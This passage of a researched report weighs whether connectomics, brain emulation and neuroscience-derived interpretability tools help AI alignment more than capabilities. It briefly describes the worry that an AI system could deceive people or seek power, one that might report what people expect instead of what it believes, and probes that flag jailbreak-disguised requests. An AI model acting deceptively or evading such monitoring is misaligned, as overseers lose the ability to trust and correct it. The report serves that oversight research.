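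Yu and colleagues used the wiring of a fly larva's 3,000-neuron brain as a fixed network and trained only the parts that feed information in and read answers out. After training on 10,000 chess games, one version solved about 60 per cent of a set of chess puzzles, nearly ten times the score of transformers trained on the same number of games. The factor of ten refers to accuracy after a small amount of training, not to the energy use that Flourish wants to reduce.

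It is also unclear whether the fly's wiring explains the result. The trained part that fed positions into the wiring received a diagram of every possible move, with labels for legal moves, captures and defended pieces, while the transformers had to infer all this from a line of text. Measuring the wiring's contribution would require replacing it with random wiring and keeping everything else the same, which Yu and colleagues did not do for chess. They made a similar comparison for images, and the fly wiring's advantage was much smaller. It scored 98 per cent on handwritten digits against 97 per cent for a random core, and 58 against 52 per cent on small colour photographs.

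### Whether the wiring or the training does the work

The most successful network built from a connectome was designed to predict the activity of a fly's neurons. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled 45,669 neurons in the part of the fly's brain that detects motion, using 1.5 million connections from the map. Neurons of the same type shared their settings, so training set only 734 numbers. The researchers trained the network to detect motion in film clips, without using any recordings from flies, and its neurons then behaved much like those measured in 26 earlier studies.

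The result needed both the map and the training. The model was poor at predicting which neurons respond to which direction of motion when it had the real wiring but random settings, or when it was trained with only a rough version of the wiring. This is strong evidence that connectomes help people understand brains, but it does not show that a fly's wiring makes for better AI, because the goal was to resemble a fly.

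To test whether the wiring itself helps, researchers usually compare it with a scrambled version. If neuron A connects to B, and C to D, they make A connect to D and C to B. After many swaps, every neuron has as many inputs and outputs as before but different partners. If the original does better, something about which neurons connect to which must matter.

Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, ran this test on the motion-detecting network. The network with the real wiring seemed to learn much faster than the randomly wired one, but both had started from settings already trained on the real wiring. When both started from scratch, the learning advantage disappeared. This doesn't settle the matter, because Dhiman trained the networks for only five or ten steps, and the scrambled versions kept at least two-thirds of the original connections.

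Two studies with more training found a real advantage. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the wiring of an adult fly's brain to control a simulated fly. The real wiring steered the fly more accurately than scrambled wiring or a standard network did, though evolution shaped the real wiring for walking. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (Cho, Kang and Kim, 2026) used tasks that no fly has faced. The study trained the strength of every connection in the male fly's map, in one case to add numbers and in another to match descriptions to sequences of touches on a fly's legs.

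| Study | Test | Real wiring | Comparison wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Small colour photographs, accuracy | 58% | 52% (random) |
| Dhiman | Direction of motion, error after five steps | 0.516 | 0.517 (scrambled) |
| Jin and colleagues | Steering error in the sharpest turn | 8.3° | 13.6° (scrambled) |
| Cho and colleagues | Sums up to 100, accuracy | 93% | 68% (scrambled) |
| Cho and colleagues | Matching descriptions, accuracy | 62% | 44% (scrambled) |

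The results from Cho and colleagues are the best evidence that fly wiring has some general value. But the tasks are tiny, and the network had 25.6 million adjustable connections for simple arithmetic. The advantage may also come from a simple feature of the wiring, its two-way connections. About 30 per cent of the real connections had a matching one in the opposite direction, compared with about 0.5 per cent in the scrambled networks. If that explains the advantage, engineers could add two-way connections to any network without another map.

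In other comparisons, the fly's wiring has done worse than scrambled wiring. When the compass team trained networks to keep track of turns, all 30 scrambled versions did better than the real wiring in one test. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) describes a case in which changing how the wiring was scrambled changed the conclusion.

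The evidence on efficiency is also mixed. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network inspired by fly vision that came close to a standard one on ImageNet with about a third as many parameters. But it needed more calculations, so it may not save power. In *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026), Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues found that the motion-detecting network used up to 100,000 times less computation than a leading artificial one when judging whether an object would hit the viewer. They attribute the saving to how few connections it has. A network with the same number of connections but without the fly's detailed wiring was similarly efficient, and it withstood almost all kinds of interference better.

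Garcia-Duran and colleagues also fooled the fly network by putting specially designed patterns on the approaching object. The patterns exploited the same weakness as an optical illusion that makes real flies turn the wrong way. Copying a brain's wiring can therefore copy its mistakes, so brain-like vision may not make AI more robust, as some hope.

Connectomes have so far given AI little that engineers couldn't get from well-trained networks with few connections. But the experiments showing this all used insect connectomes, and a map of a mammal's cortex might be more useful.

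### What a wiring map leaves out

A standard connectome shows where synapses are but does not directly measure their strength. Lappalainen and colleagues relied on the number of synapses between two neurons, which gives a rough idea of strength. Their map also lacked the electrical connections between neurons and the effects of chemicals that change how whole circuits behave. Those chemicals include *neuropeptides*, small signalling molecules that can drift past many neurons and affect any with the right receptor.

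These gaps are a bigger problem for alignment than for capabilities. An engineer who only wants a useful network can let training fill in whatever the map lacks, as Cho and colleagues did when they ignored the fly's synaptic strengths and learned new ones. But a researcher who wants to know what makes an animal kind needs the missing details as they are in the animal's brain. Training could recover such details for motion detection because researchers already knew what the circuit was for. Nobody knows in enough detail what a social circuit in the hypothalamus computes, so there is no equivalent task to train a model on.

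The hypothalamus also depends heavily on neuropeptides. In 2004, Miranda Lim, Larry Young and colleagues gave male meadow voles extra receptors for one of them, vasopressin, in part of the forebrain. The voles then began to prefer their own partners, much as prairie voles do. The comparative initiative aims to find differences like this, but a plain wiring diagram could miss them.

Light microscopes make this gap easier to fill. Payne and colleagues stained five synaptic proteins in addition to the 18 in the barcode, and the same approach could show receptors and neuropeptides. Marblestone and Payne plan to label neurotransmitters, cell types and reward circuits. These labels are close to essential for a safety funder, because without them the map would help a company like Flourish more than alignment researchers.

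### Map the hypothalamus before the cortex

If the guesses in earlier sections are right, there is a one in ten chance that powerful AI will be brain-like and, if it is, a one in five chance that developers will successfully use a reward function based on the steering circuits. Suppose a map brings an understanding of those circuits forward by x months and the discovery of the cortical algorithm forward by y months. The expected alignment speedup, a, is then 0.1 × 0.2 × x = 0.02x months, and the expected capabilities speedup, c, is 0.1y months. By this rough test, a mapping project improves the safety margin only if x is more than five times y.

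A well-labelled map of the hypothalamus and brainstem could easily pass this test, since it would show almost nothing about the cortex. The map should also cover the connected parts of the striatum and amygdala, where Byrnes expects to find the thought assessors. A map of the cortex alone would almost certainly fail. A whole-brain map is harder to judge because it would give everyone both the steering circuits and the cortex. It would pass if it sped up understanding of the steering circuits by six months and of the cortical algorithm by two weeks, but it would fail if the cortical speedup were two months. The elephantnose fish makes the two-month figure more plausible than Byrnes assumed in 2023.

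Cheaper mapping methods are even harder to judge, because E11 Bio shares its methods openly and anyone can use them to map the cortex. Payne promotes brain maps as a route to continual learning and energy efficiency as well as to safer AI. On the other hand, Flourish can afford to develop its own methods, while no company has an obvious reason to map a vole's hypothalamus, so a foundation's money makes more difference to mapping the hypothalamus.

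Connectomics as a whole helps alignment slightly more than it speeds up capabilities, but by less than Byrnes thought, and only if researchers map the right regions with the right labels. A funder who wants that benefit should make those regions and labels a condition of the grant. There may also be little time to act, since a map finished in 2030 won't improve safety if powerful AI has already arrived.

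## Emulating whole brains and parts of brains

Byrnes also values wiring maps as a step towards *whole brain emulation*, a computer program that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as its owner would. An emulated person would be a general intelligence that started out with human values, so some people have hoped that emulation would arrive before any other kind of powerful AI. But researchers might learn to run useful parts of a brain long before a whole one, and AI developers might use those parts.

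### What an emulation needs besides a map

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the right outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes as the brain. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer would either remember the event or report that it couldn't.

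A wiring map leaves out much of what determines how a cell behaves. In a common simple model, called *leaky integrate-and-fire*, a neuron adds up its inputs, loses a little of the total at each moment, and fires when the total passes a threshold. Suppose a neuron receives 2 units every millisecond, keeps 90 per cent of its previous total, and fires at 10. Its total goes 2, 3.8, 5.4 and so on, and it fires in the seventh millisecond. If the same neuron, with the same wiring, kept only 80 per cent, its total would approach 10 but never reach it, so it would never fire.

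Connections also change with experience, which neuroscientists call *plasticity*. An emulation without plasticity could behave for a while but not learn. Emulations also need to account for chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in a worm's head and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals, such as neuropeptides, that act outside synapses. As of 2025, no simulation of the worm included neuropeptides.

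A brain also needs a body and surroundings, since what an animal senses next depends on what it has just done. To judge whether a model succeeds, researchers can check whether it predicts recordings that they didn't use to build it, moves like the animal, and reacts in the same way when they switch particular neurons on or off. But one researcher told the McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, that there is no scientific consensus on what "good enough" means. An emulation of a person would have to be very accurate, because small errors in how it learns could add up over months.

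### Worms, fish and flies

The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published a map of its wiring in 1986. Forty years later, nobody has emulated it. Zanichelli and colleagues blame a shortage of data more than a shortage of computing power.

OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, can make a simulated worm crawl. Its builders had measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels, the pores that let electric charge in and out of cells, so they inferred the rest from other species. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues released BAAIWorm, which models 136 of the worm's neurons in detail and lets the simulated body send signals back to the brain. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical. The researchers used an optimisation program to set the synapses' properties so that the network's activity would resemble recordings, without strictly matching the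 neurotransmitter each synapse uses.

In the same year, Simeon and colleagues trained standard artificial neural networks, with no biology built in, on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict up to about 20 seconds of neural activity. Predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, if accuracy keeps improving with data at the same rate.

Models of the larval zebrafish brain, which has about 100,000 neurons, cover particular circuits. One used a wiring map to predict the neural activity that holds the eyes in position. Another included a simulated body and reproduced the fish's habit of swimming along with a moving background.

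In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a model of 139,255 fruit fly neurons to a simulated body, which walked, turned and groomed its antennae, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). The model used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and had no plasticity, so the simulated fly couldn't form memories. The model was based on a wiring map that covers the brain but not the nerve cord, so something other than the fly's own wiring had to turn the brain's commands into steps.

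| Model | What it reproduced | How researchers filled the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Worm, OpenWorm | Basic crawling | Inferred ion channels from other species |
| Worm, BAAIWorm | Zigzagging towards a chemical | Fitted synapses to recordings |
| Worm, Simeon and colleagues | Up to 20 seconds of neural activity | Trained the whole model on recordings |
| Fly motion vision, Lappalainen and colleagues | Neurons' responses to moving images | Trained 734 settings on a motion task |
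| Fly brain, Eon Systems | Walking, turning and grooming | Used simplified neurons and left out plasticity |

None of these emulates a whole animal in the sense the hopeful argument requires, because none reproduces how the animal learns over its life. That omission may be easy to overlook, since even the field's minimum standard for an emulation doesn't seem to require plasticity, as a critic discussed below points out.

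Better models will need better recordings. No one has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The closest attempts recorded about 80 per cent of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the nervous system in worms, usually too slowly to catch individual spikes. Computers are less of an obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain needs about 100 trillion operations per second. A single AI chip can manage that, but the model needs several times as much memory as one chip holds.

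*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, the project's short summary, estimates that emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons would cost somewhat over $100 million and could happen within a decade. A human emulation would cost at least $10 billion. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away.

### The case for emulating a person first

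Emulations might help with alignment because we already know roughly what people are like. An emulation of a kind and sensible person should be kind and sensible, at least at first, without anyone having to write a reward function. It could then work on alignment. A hundred copies of one good researcher, each running at ten times human speed, would do a thousand years of work in a year. Emulations could also do jobs that companies would otherwise give to less trustworthy AI. Shulman notes in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that many scientists expect emulations to be able to replace human labour in almost every role.

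People who worry about AI have long wanted emulation to arrive before other powerful AI, but have rarely expected it to. Byrnes cites the report of a workshop held around the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, as an example of this view.

Nick Bostrom was ambivalent about emulation in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought emulations would be easier to understand than other AI and might inherit human motives. But humanity would still have to deal with other AI later, and so would have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one. He also warned that a push for emulation might instead produce "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without its values. He considered this the worst of the likely outcomes. According to notes for *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a survey he ran with Vincent Müller found that 46 per cent of participants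 at conferences on general AI picked emulation as one of the approaches likely to contribute most to human-level AI, while none of the respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors did.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013), Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg thought emulation itself would be safer if it came early, while computers were slow, because its effects would then be more gradual. They also tentatively favoured scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understood them, so that many different people could be emulated at the start. Much depended on computer security, since someone who can steal computing power can run a stolen copy of a person. Shulman warns that competition could also favour groups of copies so loyal to one another that individual members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group might not keep the values of the person it was copied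 from.

The argument about human values is as strong as it was, but the economic one is much weaker because language models already do a lot of the work that emulations were supposed to take over. Timing has also become a bigger problem. *Digital people could make AI safer* is optimistic about emulation but acknowledges that emulated people seem a long way off, while AI might be very near. It suggests that the research could help sooner by improving connections between brains and computers.

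### Why partial success could be worse than none

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on the mathematics of AI alignment, published *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* in 2026. He accepts that a true human emulation would be very helpful, because an emulated person could make themself more intelligent and perhaps stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. But he objects to what researchers would have to produce on the way to one.

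A *partial brain emulation* is a model that reproduces some useful part of a brain's workings but not the whole, or the means to make such a model. It might be an accurate long-term model of one neuron, or a method of copying a small piece of cortex. Benson-Tilsen argues that the parts of a brain vary enormously in how hard they are to reach, measure and understand, so researchers will master some of them years before others. Either these early parts are no use for intelligence, in which case the project hasn't got far, or AI developers will want them and will be better placed to exploit them than the emulation researchers. He names Flourish and Astera Neuro, another well-funded group, as organisations that would be eager to use such work.

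The harm therefore starts before the benefit, which arrives only when the emulation is complete. Suppose a useful partial emulation would bring powerful AI forward by 12 months, and a complete human emulation would bring alignment methods forward by 60 months. Let r be the chance that a project with a partial emulation completes the full one in time. The expected change in the safety margin is then 60r − 12 months, so reaching the partial stage helps only if r is above 20 per cent. The worm suggests that r is much lower, since researchers have had its wiring map for 40 years and still haven't emulated its 300 neurons.

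However, the worm also poses a problem for Benson-Tilsen's argument, because AI developers have had decades to learn something valuable from worm and fly models and have learned very little. He replies that brain emulation has not progressed far enough to offer them much. That may be true, but then the main premise of his argument is untested, and the 12 months in the calculation could easily be one month or none.

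When researchers can't measure part of a brain, they can use machine learning to train the model until it works anyway, as several of the teams in the table did. Benson-Tilsen's other main point is that this gradually removes the reason for trusting an emulation, because it is much easier to find a mechanism that works than to find the one that people have. He imagines an emulation that resembles a person for 30 seconds and then stops resembling one, as its artificial learning rules change it in ways that no human mind would change.

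An invented example shows how a good fit can hide this. Suppose one neuron's effect on another equals the amount of chemical it releases times the second neuron's sensitivity, and recordings show an effect of 6. A model trained on these recordings could have a release of 2 and a sensitivity of 3, or a release of 6 and a sensitivity of 1, and both would fit perfectly. If learning then raises the amount released by 1, the first model predicts an effect of 3 × 3 = 9 and the second predicts 7 × 1 = 7.

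Experimenters could tell these models apart by changing the release and observing the effect, which is why Zanichelli and colleagues want far more experiments that disturb neurons, not just recordings of them. Such experiments are feasible in worms and fish but mostly not in people. The essay is therefore hard to rebut when it argues that a human emulation would have to rely on guesses where measurements matter most to the safety argument.

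### Could a project avoid the problem?

One suggestion is to start with small animals. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* notes that an emulated worm would probably come first and give society some warning, but it also raises the concern that the technology could help people build less safe AI. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay adds that an emulated mouse would never turn into a superintelligence, however long it ran. Benson-Tilsen agrees that the mouse itself is not the danger, but someone else could take the model of its cortex, make it many times larger and train it to do something useful. That fear is reasonable if the cortex uses one learning algorithm throughout, as the evidence partly suggests. Starting with mice makes the research easier to check but doesn't stop other people from taking the useful parts.

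A single well-funded project could keep others from using its unfinished parts by publishing nothing until it had a complete emulation, if the secrecy held. Benson-Tilsen considers this implausible because the work would take many years, staff would leave and take what they knew with them, and news that a method worked would encourage others to look for it. Neuroscience also depends on a large open literature. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively recommended open research, provided that computers could be made secure, but they were thinking about who would control finished emulations. Openness may help with that, but it makes the unfinished parts easier to take. A secret project would protect those parts but worsen the problem of control, and its results would probably leak anyway.

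Perhaps researchers could copy a brain without understanding it, which would leave no insights for anyone to take. Benson-Tilsen answers that the tools for copying a whole brain could copy a piece of cortex first. Byrnes doubts that copying without understanding would work at all. In his reply to the essay, he points out that even the fastest modern computer can't simulate every transistor of the 1972 video game Pong in real time. To run a brain, programmers would have to leave out nearly all of its physical detail, and they can't know what is safe to leave out until they understand what the rest is doing.

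Byrnes therefore expects people to understand the brain well enough to build a brain-like AGI before they can emulate anyone's brain. He gives several reasons why emulation might take years longer. An AI developer can replace any missing piece with an artificial one, while an emulation needs the original. The best way to run the brain's algorithms on a chip may differ so much from the way neurons run them that a person's memories would be lost. Some memories might depend on chemistry that a wiring map doesn't record. And an adult's brain has spent decades learning to control one particular body, so it might cope badly with a simulated one. He acknowledges that people adapt to paralysis, so this last problem may be the least serious.

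A more modest plan is to emulate only fast electrical activity and leave out the slow changes behind learning, which are the most dangerous part of the brain to reveal. Benson-Tilsen thinks this would also lose most of the benefit, since the result might resemble a person for half a minute but not for ten minutes. He compares the usefulness of an emulation that resembles a person for one minute to that of a modern language model.

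In the comments, Benson-Tilsen and another writer discuss whether people could get more from such snapshots by running huge numbers of them, each for a fixed time, and having them pass work to one another. Benson-Tilsen is very sceptical that this could rescue humanity if each copy lasted two minutes, finds it faintly plausible at five or ten hours, and thinks a month would probably be enough. But a copy that works for hours has to remember what it has learned, so the plan becomes useful at about the point where it needs plasticity. Leaving out learning avoids harm, but it doesn't produce anything that would help much with alignment.

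The strongest reply is to *have scans ready*. If nobody has mapped a human brain by the time someone understands the brain's algorithms, emulation researchers will be many years behind the developers of brain-like AGI. If complete human maps already exist, the two groups could finish at nearly the same time. Byrnes thinks that, with luck and good secrecy, there might even be a few years in which emulations exist and other brain-like AGI does not. Benson-Tilsen partly agrees. He says that if a company had already discovered the dangerous algorithms but not yet turned them into a powerful AI, an emulation project would reveal little that was new and might be worth attempting.

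If Byrnes is right about maps of the cortex, scans alone would not help AI developers much. The difficulty is timing, since Byrnes imagines a basic human connectome in about 2040, or 2050 if money is short, and making use of it would take years. The plan therefore depends on powerful AI arriving slowly or governments delaying it.

### Does any of this matter if AI is already advancing?

The same commenter who defended the mouse argues that partial emulations don't matter. AI companies are improving their systems quickly without any help from brains, so either governments stop them or emulation research makes no difference. Benson-Tilsen has a good answer. Anyone who hopes that an emulated person will rescue the situation must believe that human brains can do something important that AI can't. In that case, a project would get this ability into a computer before the emulation was finished,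 and AI developers would want it. If brains have no such advantage, AI developers would have less to take from the project, but an emulated person would also be less help. He adds that a pause on AI would be harder to maintain if emulation research kept producing new algorithms.

This leaves out the possibility that an emulated person is valuable for their character rather than their ability. An emulated person no cleverer than the best AI systems could still be useful for checking those systems' work, if other people had better reasons to trust that person. Knowing how brains produce a trustworthy character would also be of little use to someone who only wanted a more capable system. But nobody can copy that character without the learning, since judgement depends on both. The possibility is a better argument for studying the steering subsystem than for emulating a person.

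Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen agree on more than their long exchange might suggest. Byrnes weakly guesses that an unspecified emulation project would do net harm, and he agrees with the main argument about projects that aim to emulate a person. They disagree about connectomics. Benson-Tilsen mostly wants to delay AGI as long as possible and doubts that anyone can solve alignment soon, so even a small acceleration seems like a bad trade to him. Byrnes thinks people have to try to solve alignment because AGI can't be delayed forever, and he will accept a small risk of acceleration to learn about human drives.

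### Scanning brains and making them run

This disagreement is easier to handle if a funder judges collecting data separately from building working models. Scanning a dead brain gives a snapshot, which keeps emulation possible and, as argued in the previous section, helps more with the steering circuits than with the cortex's learning rule. Benson-Tilsen believes publishing even a mouse's connectome would make partial emulations significantly easier, so the risk is not zero. But existing samples of mouse cortex already contain much of what he is worried about.

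Some data collection deserves more caution. Recording the same synapses in the cortex before, during and after learning would show how they change, which a snapshot cannot. A funder should treat such a project like any other search for the cortex's learning rule.

Working models lean further towards capabilities, especially general methods for turning a map into a running network. Zanichelli and colleagues want to develop such methods in small animals and then apply them to mammals. Holler and colleagues made some progress in 2021 by showing that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength. A method that predicted only strength would be fairly harmless. If it also predicted how each synapse would change with experience, anybody with a map of the cortex could try to run it as a network and enlarge it. A complete emulation would probably need such a method.

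A model of a worm or a fly probably barely changes a or c, so a funder can judge it by its value to biology. A working model of the hypothalamus could be worth funding on safety grounds, since it might show how a brain computes its rewards. Emulating a whole person is not worth funding on those grounds unless powerful AI turns out to be decades away or someone finds a way to complete the last steps without first revealing how the cortex works.

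## Neuroscience methods for looking inside AI systems

Neuroscientists work out what the parts of a brain do by recording from, damaging and stimulating them. AI researchers now study artificial networks in much the same way. They borrow neuroscience's methods of analysis rather than the brain's design, so this research ought to help alignment without making AI much more capable.

Looking inside AI systems could help with alignment. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that training could produce a system that deceives people or seeks power, and that people will struggle to detect this unless they can see inside it. The essay in The Transmitter adds that neuroscientists have a head start of several decades in making sense of tangled networks. The value of that head start depends on which of their methods have carried over to AI.

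### From photographs to language models

Hubel and Wiesel found that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, but not why. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), tested the idea that the cortex uses a *sparse code*, in which only a few cells out of many are active at once. Their program described a small patch of a photograph as a sum of patterns, each multiplied by a strength. It looked for the patterns that minimised

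Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ)

where I is the patch, φᵢ is a pattern and aᵢ is its strength. The first term is the error in reconstructing the patch, added up over its pixels. The second charges for every active pattern, with S(aᵢ) being, for example, the absolute value of aᵢ, and λ sets how much this matters.

Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of the American Northwest. The program used no brain data, yet most of the patterns became short edges at a particular place and angle, much like those that simple cells respond to most strongly. Principal components, which summarise the same kind of patches without requiring sparseness, mostly looked nothing like what cells respond to.

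A *sparse autoencoder* does the same with the activity inside an AI system. It minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

where h lists the activities of the neurons in one part of the network, D holds a large set of candidate *features*, and z gives their strengths. If S is the absolute value, this is Olshausen and Field's formula with neurons in place of pixels. The main difference is speed. Their program had to search for the best strengths for every patch, while an autoencoder learns to estimate them in one step, which makes it practical for large language models.

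Researchers need a method like this because most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things. According to Mineault and colleagues, estimates of the share with a single clear meaning range from 0 to 35 per cent. The leading explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

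In an invented example, two neurons represent three features, with French text as (1, 0), legal text as (0, 1) and football as (0.6, 0.8). On one sentence, the neurons' activities are (3, 4). The autoencoder could decompose this into 3 units of French plus 4 of legal text, or into 5 units of football. Both reconstruct the activities exactly, so only the penalty on feature activity separates them. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the autoencoder selects football, which is wrong if the sentence came from a French contract.

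This kind of error seems to be common. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading autoencoder designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, while still accounting for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a network uses. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that the automatic scores researchers use to judge whether features make sense can't tell a trained network from one with random weights. A random network has learned nothing, so these scores are weak evidence of what training produced.

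The underlying hypotheses are also unproven. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that neurons can have mixed meanings even when a network has enough of them to give every feature its own. Also, not every concept corresponds to a single direction. For example, some language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle.

Sparse autoencoders have extracted millions of features from large models, many of them much easier to interpret than single neurons. Researchers can test a feature better by changing it and observing what happens.

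### From lesions and stimulation to ablation and steering

Scoville and Milner learned what the hippocampus does by studying a patient who had lost much of his. The equivalent in AI is *ablation*, which means setting a neuron or feature to zero and seeing what the model can no longer do. AI researchers can also do something surgeons can't, called *activation patching*, which means copying activity from one run of a model into another. For example, a model might be completing "The capital of France is". If copying in activity from the same sentence about Italy changes its answer from Paris to Rome, that activity carried information about which country the sentence named.

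*Steering* resembles stimulation. The researcher adds a direction v to the network's activity, with a strength α:

new h = h + αv

A simple way to find v is to subtract the average activity on one kind of answer from the average on another. If two neurons average (5, 2) on polite answers and (3, 3) on rude ones, v is (2, −1). Adding v with a strength of 2 changes an activity of (1, 4) to (5, 2), the polite average. Researchers can also increase the activity of a feature from a sparse autoencoder. In 2024 Anthropic did this to a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the answers from its model Claude kept returning to the bridge.

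In 2025, Anthropic researchers combined features and interventions to trace how a model reaches an answer. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku first represented Texas and then Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. But the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

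Steering has also done badly against simpler methods. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared ways of making two of Google's Gemma models bring a given concept into their answers. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and fine-tuning came second. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that this comparison was unfair to sparse autoencoders because many of the features had poor labels. When they relabelled features using users' tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, steering came close to a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, but still did worse than prompting.

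Prompting has an advantage over steering, since developers train models to follow instructions. But it would be the wrong tool for the problem that worries Amodei, because a system that was deceiving people might ignore a request to stop. Jørgensen and Hansen, however, describe steering as controlled damage to the model and think it suits research better than products.

### From recording cells to reading directions

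In 2005, neuroscientists recording from epilepsy patients described single neurons that responded to one person or place, including one that fired for photographs of the actor Jennifer Aniston. In 2021, OpenAI researchers found similar neurons in CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. One responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider".

Other work on image networks followed the methods of visual neuroscience even more closely. Researchers looked for the pictures that most excited certain neurons, guessed that these neurons detected curves, and measured how the neurons responded as a curve's angle and bend changed. They then wrote a circuit by hand to do the same job, and it reproduced the main findings. This is a demanding test of understanding, and neuroscientists can rarely attempt anything like it in an animal.

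During the 2010s, neuroscientists increasingly studied populations of neurons instead of single ones, and interpretability researchers later did the same. The simplest population method is a *linear probe*, which multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. Neuroscientists use similar calculations to infer what an animal is seeing from its brain activity.

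In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared linear probes with sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful user requests from a model's activity. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from different sources, some disguised with jailbreaks that the training examples had not included. The probes were almost perfect. No single autoencoder feature worked even on the training examples. A combination of about 20 features did, but it was clearly worse on the test examples, and retraining the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team then moved most of its effort away from basic research on sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports similar results across a wider range of detection tasks.

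Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disputes what the DeepMind result means. He thinks that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not beat a probe at this task, so the result counts against interpretability in general as much as against sparse autoencoders. He also doesn't count a probe as interpretability if people use it only to sort requests and never examine what it found. The DeepMind researchers reply that they drew on several failures besides this one, and that it should not be so hard to find a use for a really good tool.

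Marks hopes that understanding a system's features will help when no training examples could separate good behaviour from bad. For example, one system might report what it believes, while another reports what it expects people to believe. If people can't tell when they are mistaken, both systems give the same answers on every example people can label, so those examples can't train a probe to tell the systems apart. Someone who understood the features behind the answers might still distinguish them. This is the best reason to keep working on methods that currently perform worse than probes, but nobody has shown that these methods can make this distinction in a case that matters.

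The newest tools translate a model's activity into ordinary language, often using a copy of the model trained to describe that activity. Barez and colleagues cite 2026 experiments in which AI agents tried to predict how a model would behave if its situation changed. The agents did no better with these tools than with transcripts alone.

### How much neuroscience contributed

Neuroscience's influence is clearest for sparse autoencoders, though even there it is indirect. *Steered Generation via Gradient Descent on Sparse Features* (2025) traces sparse coding with large sets of patterns to the signal-processing work of Mallat and Zhang in 1993. Olshausen and Field's advance was to learn the patterns from data. Machine learning researchers adopted the idea in the 2000s, long before anyone needed it for language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*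 (2023), one of the first papers to apply the method to language models, cites an earlier machine learning study as its motivation and mentions the visual cortex only as an area where others had used similar methods. Without Olshausen and Field, engineers would probably have learned patterns from data somewhat later, but still in time to use the method on language models.

For the other two transfers, neuroscience mostly supplied names and habits of thought. Anyone trying to understand a machine will eventually remove a part or change a signal, and linear classifiers date from 1930s statistics. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers may already have absorbed most of what neuroscience can offer here. Much of what remains deals with problems that artificial networks don't have, such as noisy recordings from a small sample of cells. Mineault and colleagues see more promise in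 methods for analysing wiring maps and systems that change over time, which interpretability researchers have seldom used.

### The microprocessor test

Neuroscientists have also warned about their own methods. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard techniques to a simulation of the chip in an early Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip completely, so anyone can check whether the techniques give the right answer. The study treated the chip's 3,510 transistors as neurons and three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as behaviours.

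Jonas and Kording first disabled the transistors one at a time. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors kept all the games from starting. Another 200 each stopped two games, and 186 each stopped only one. The transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, and these 186 did jobs that only one game happened to need while it was starting. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong.

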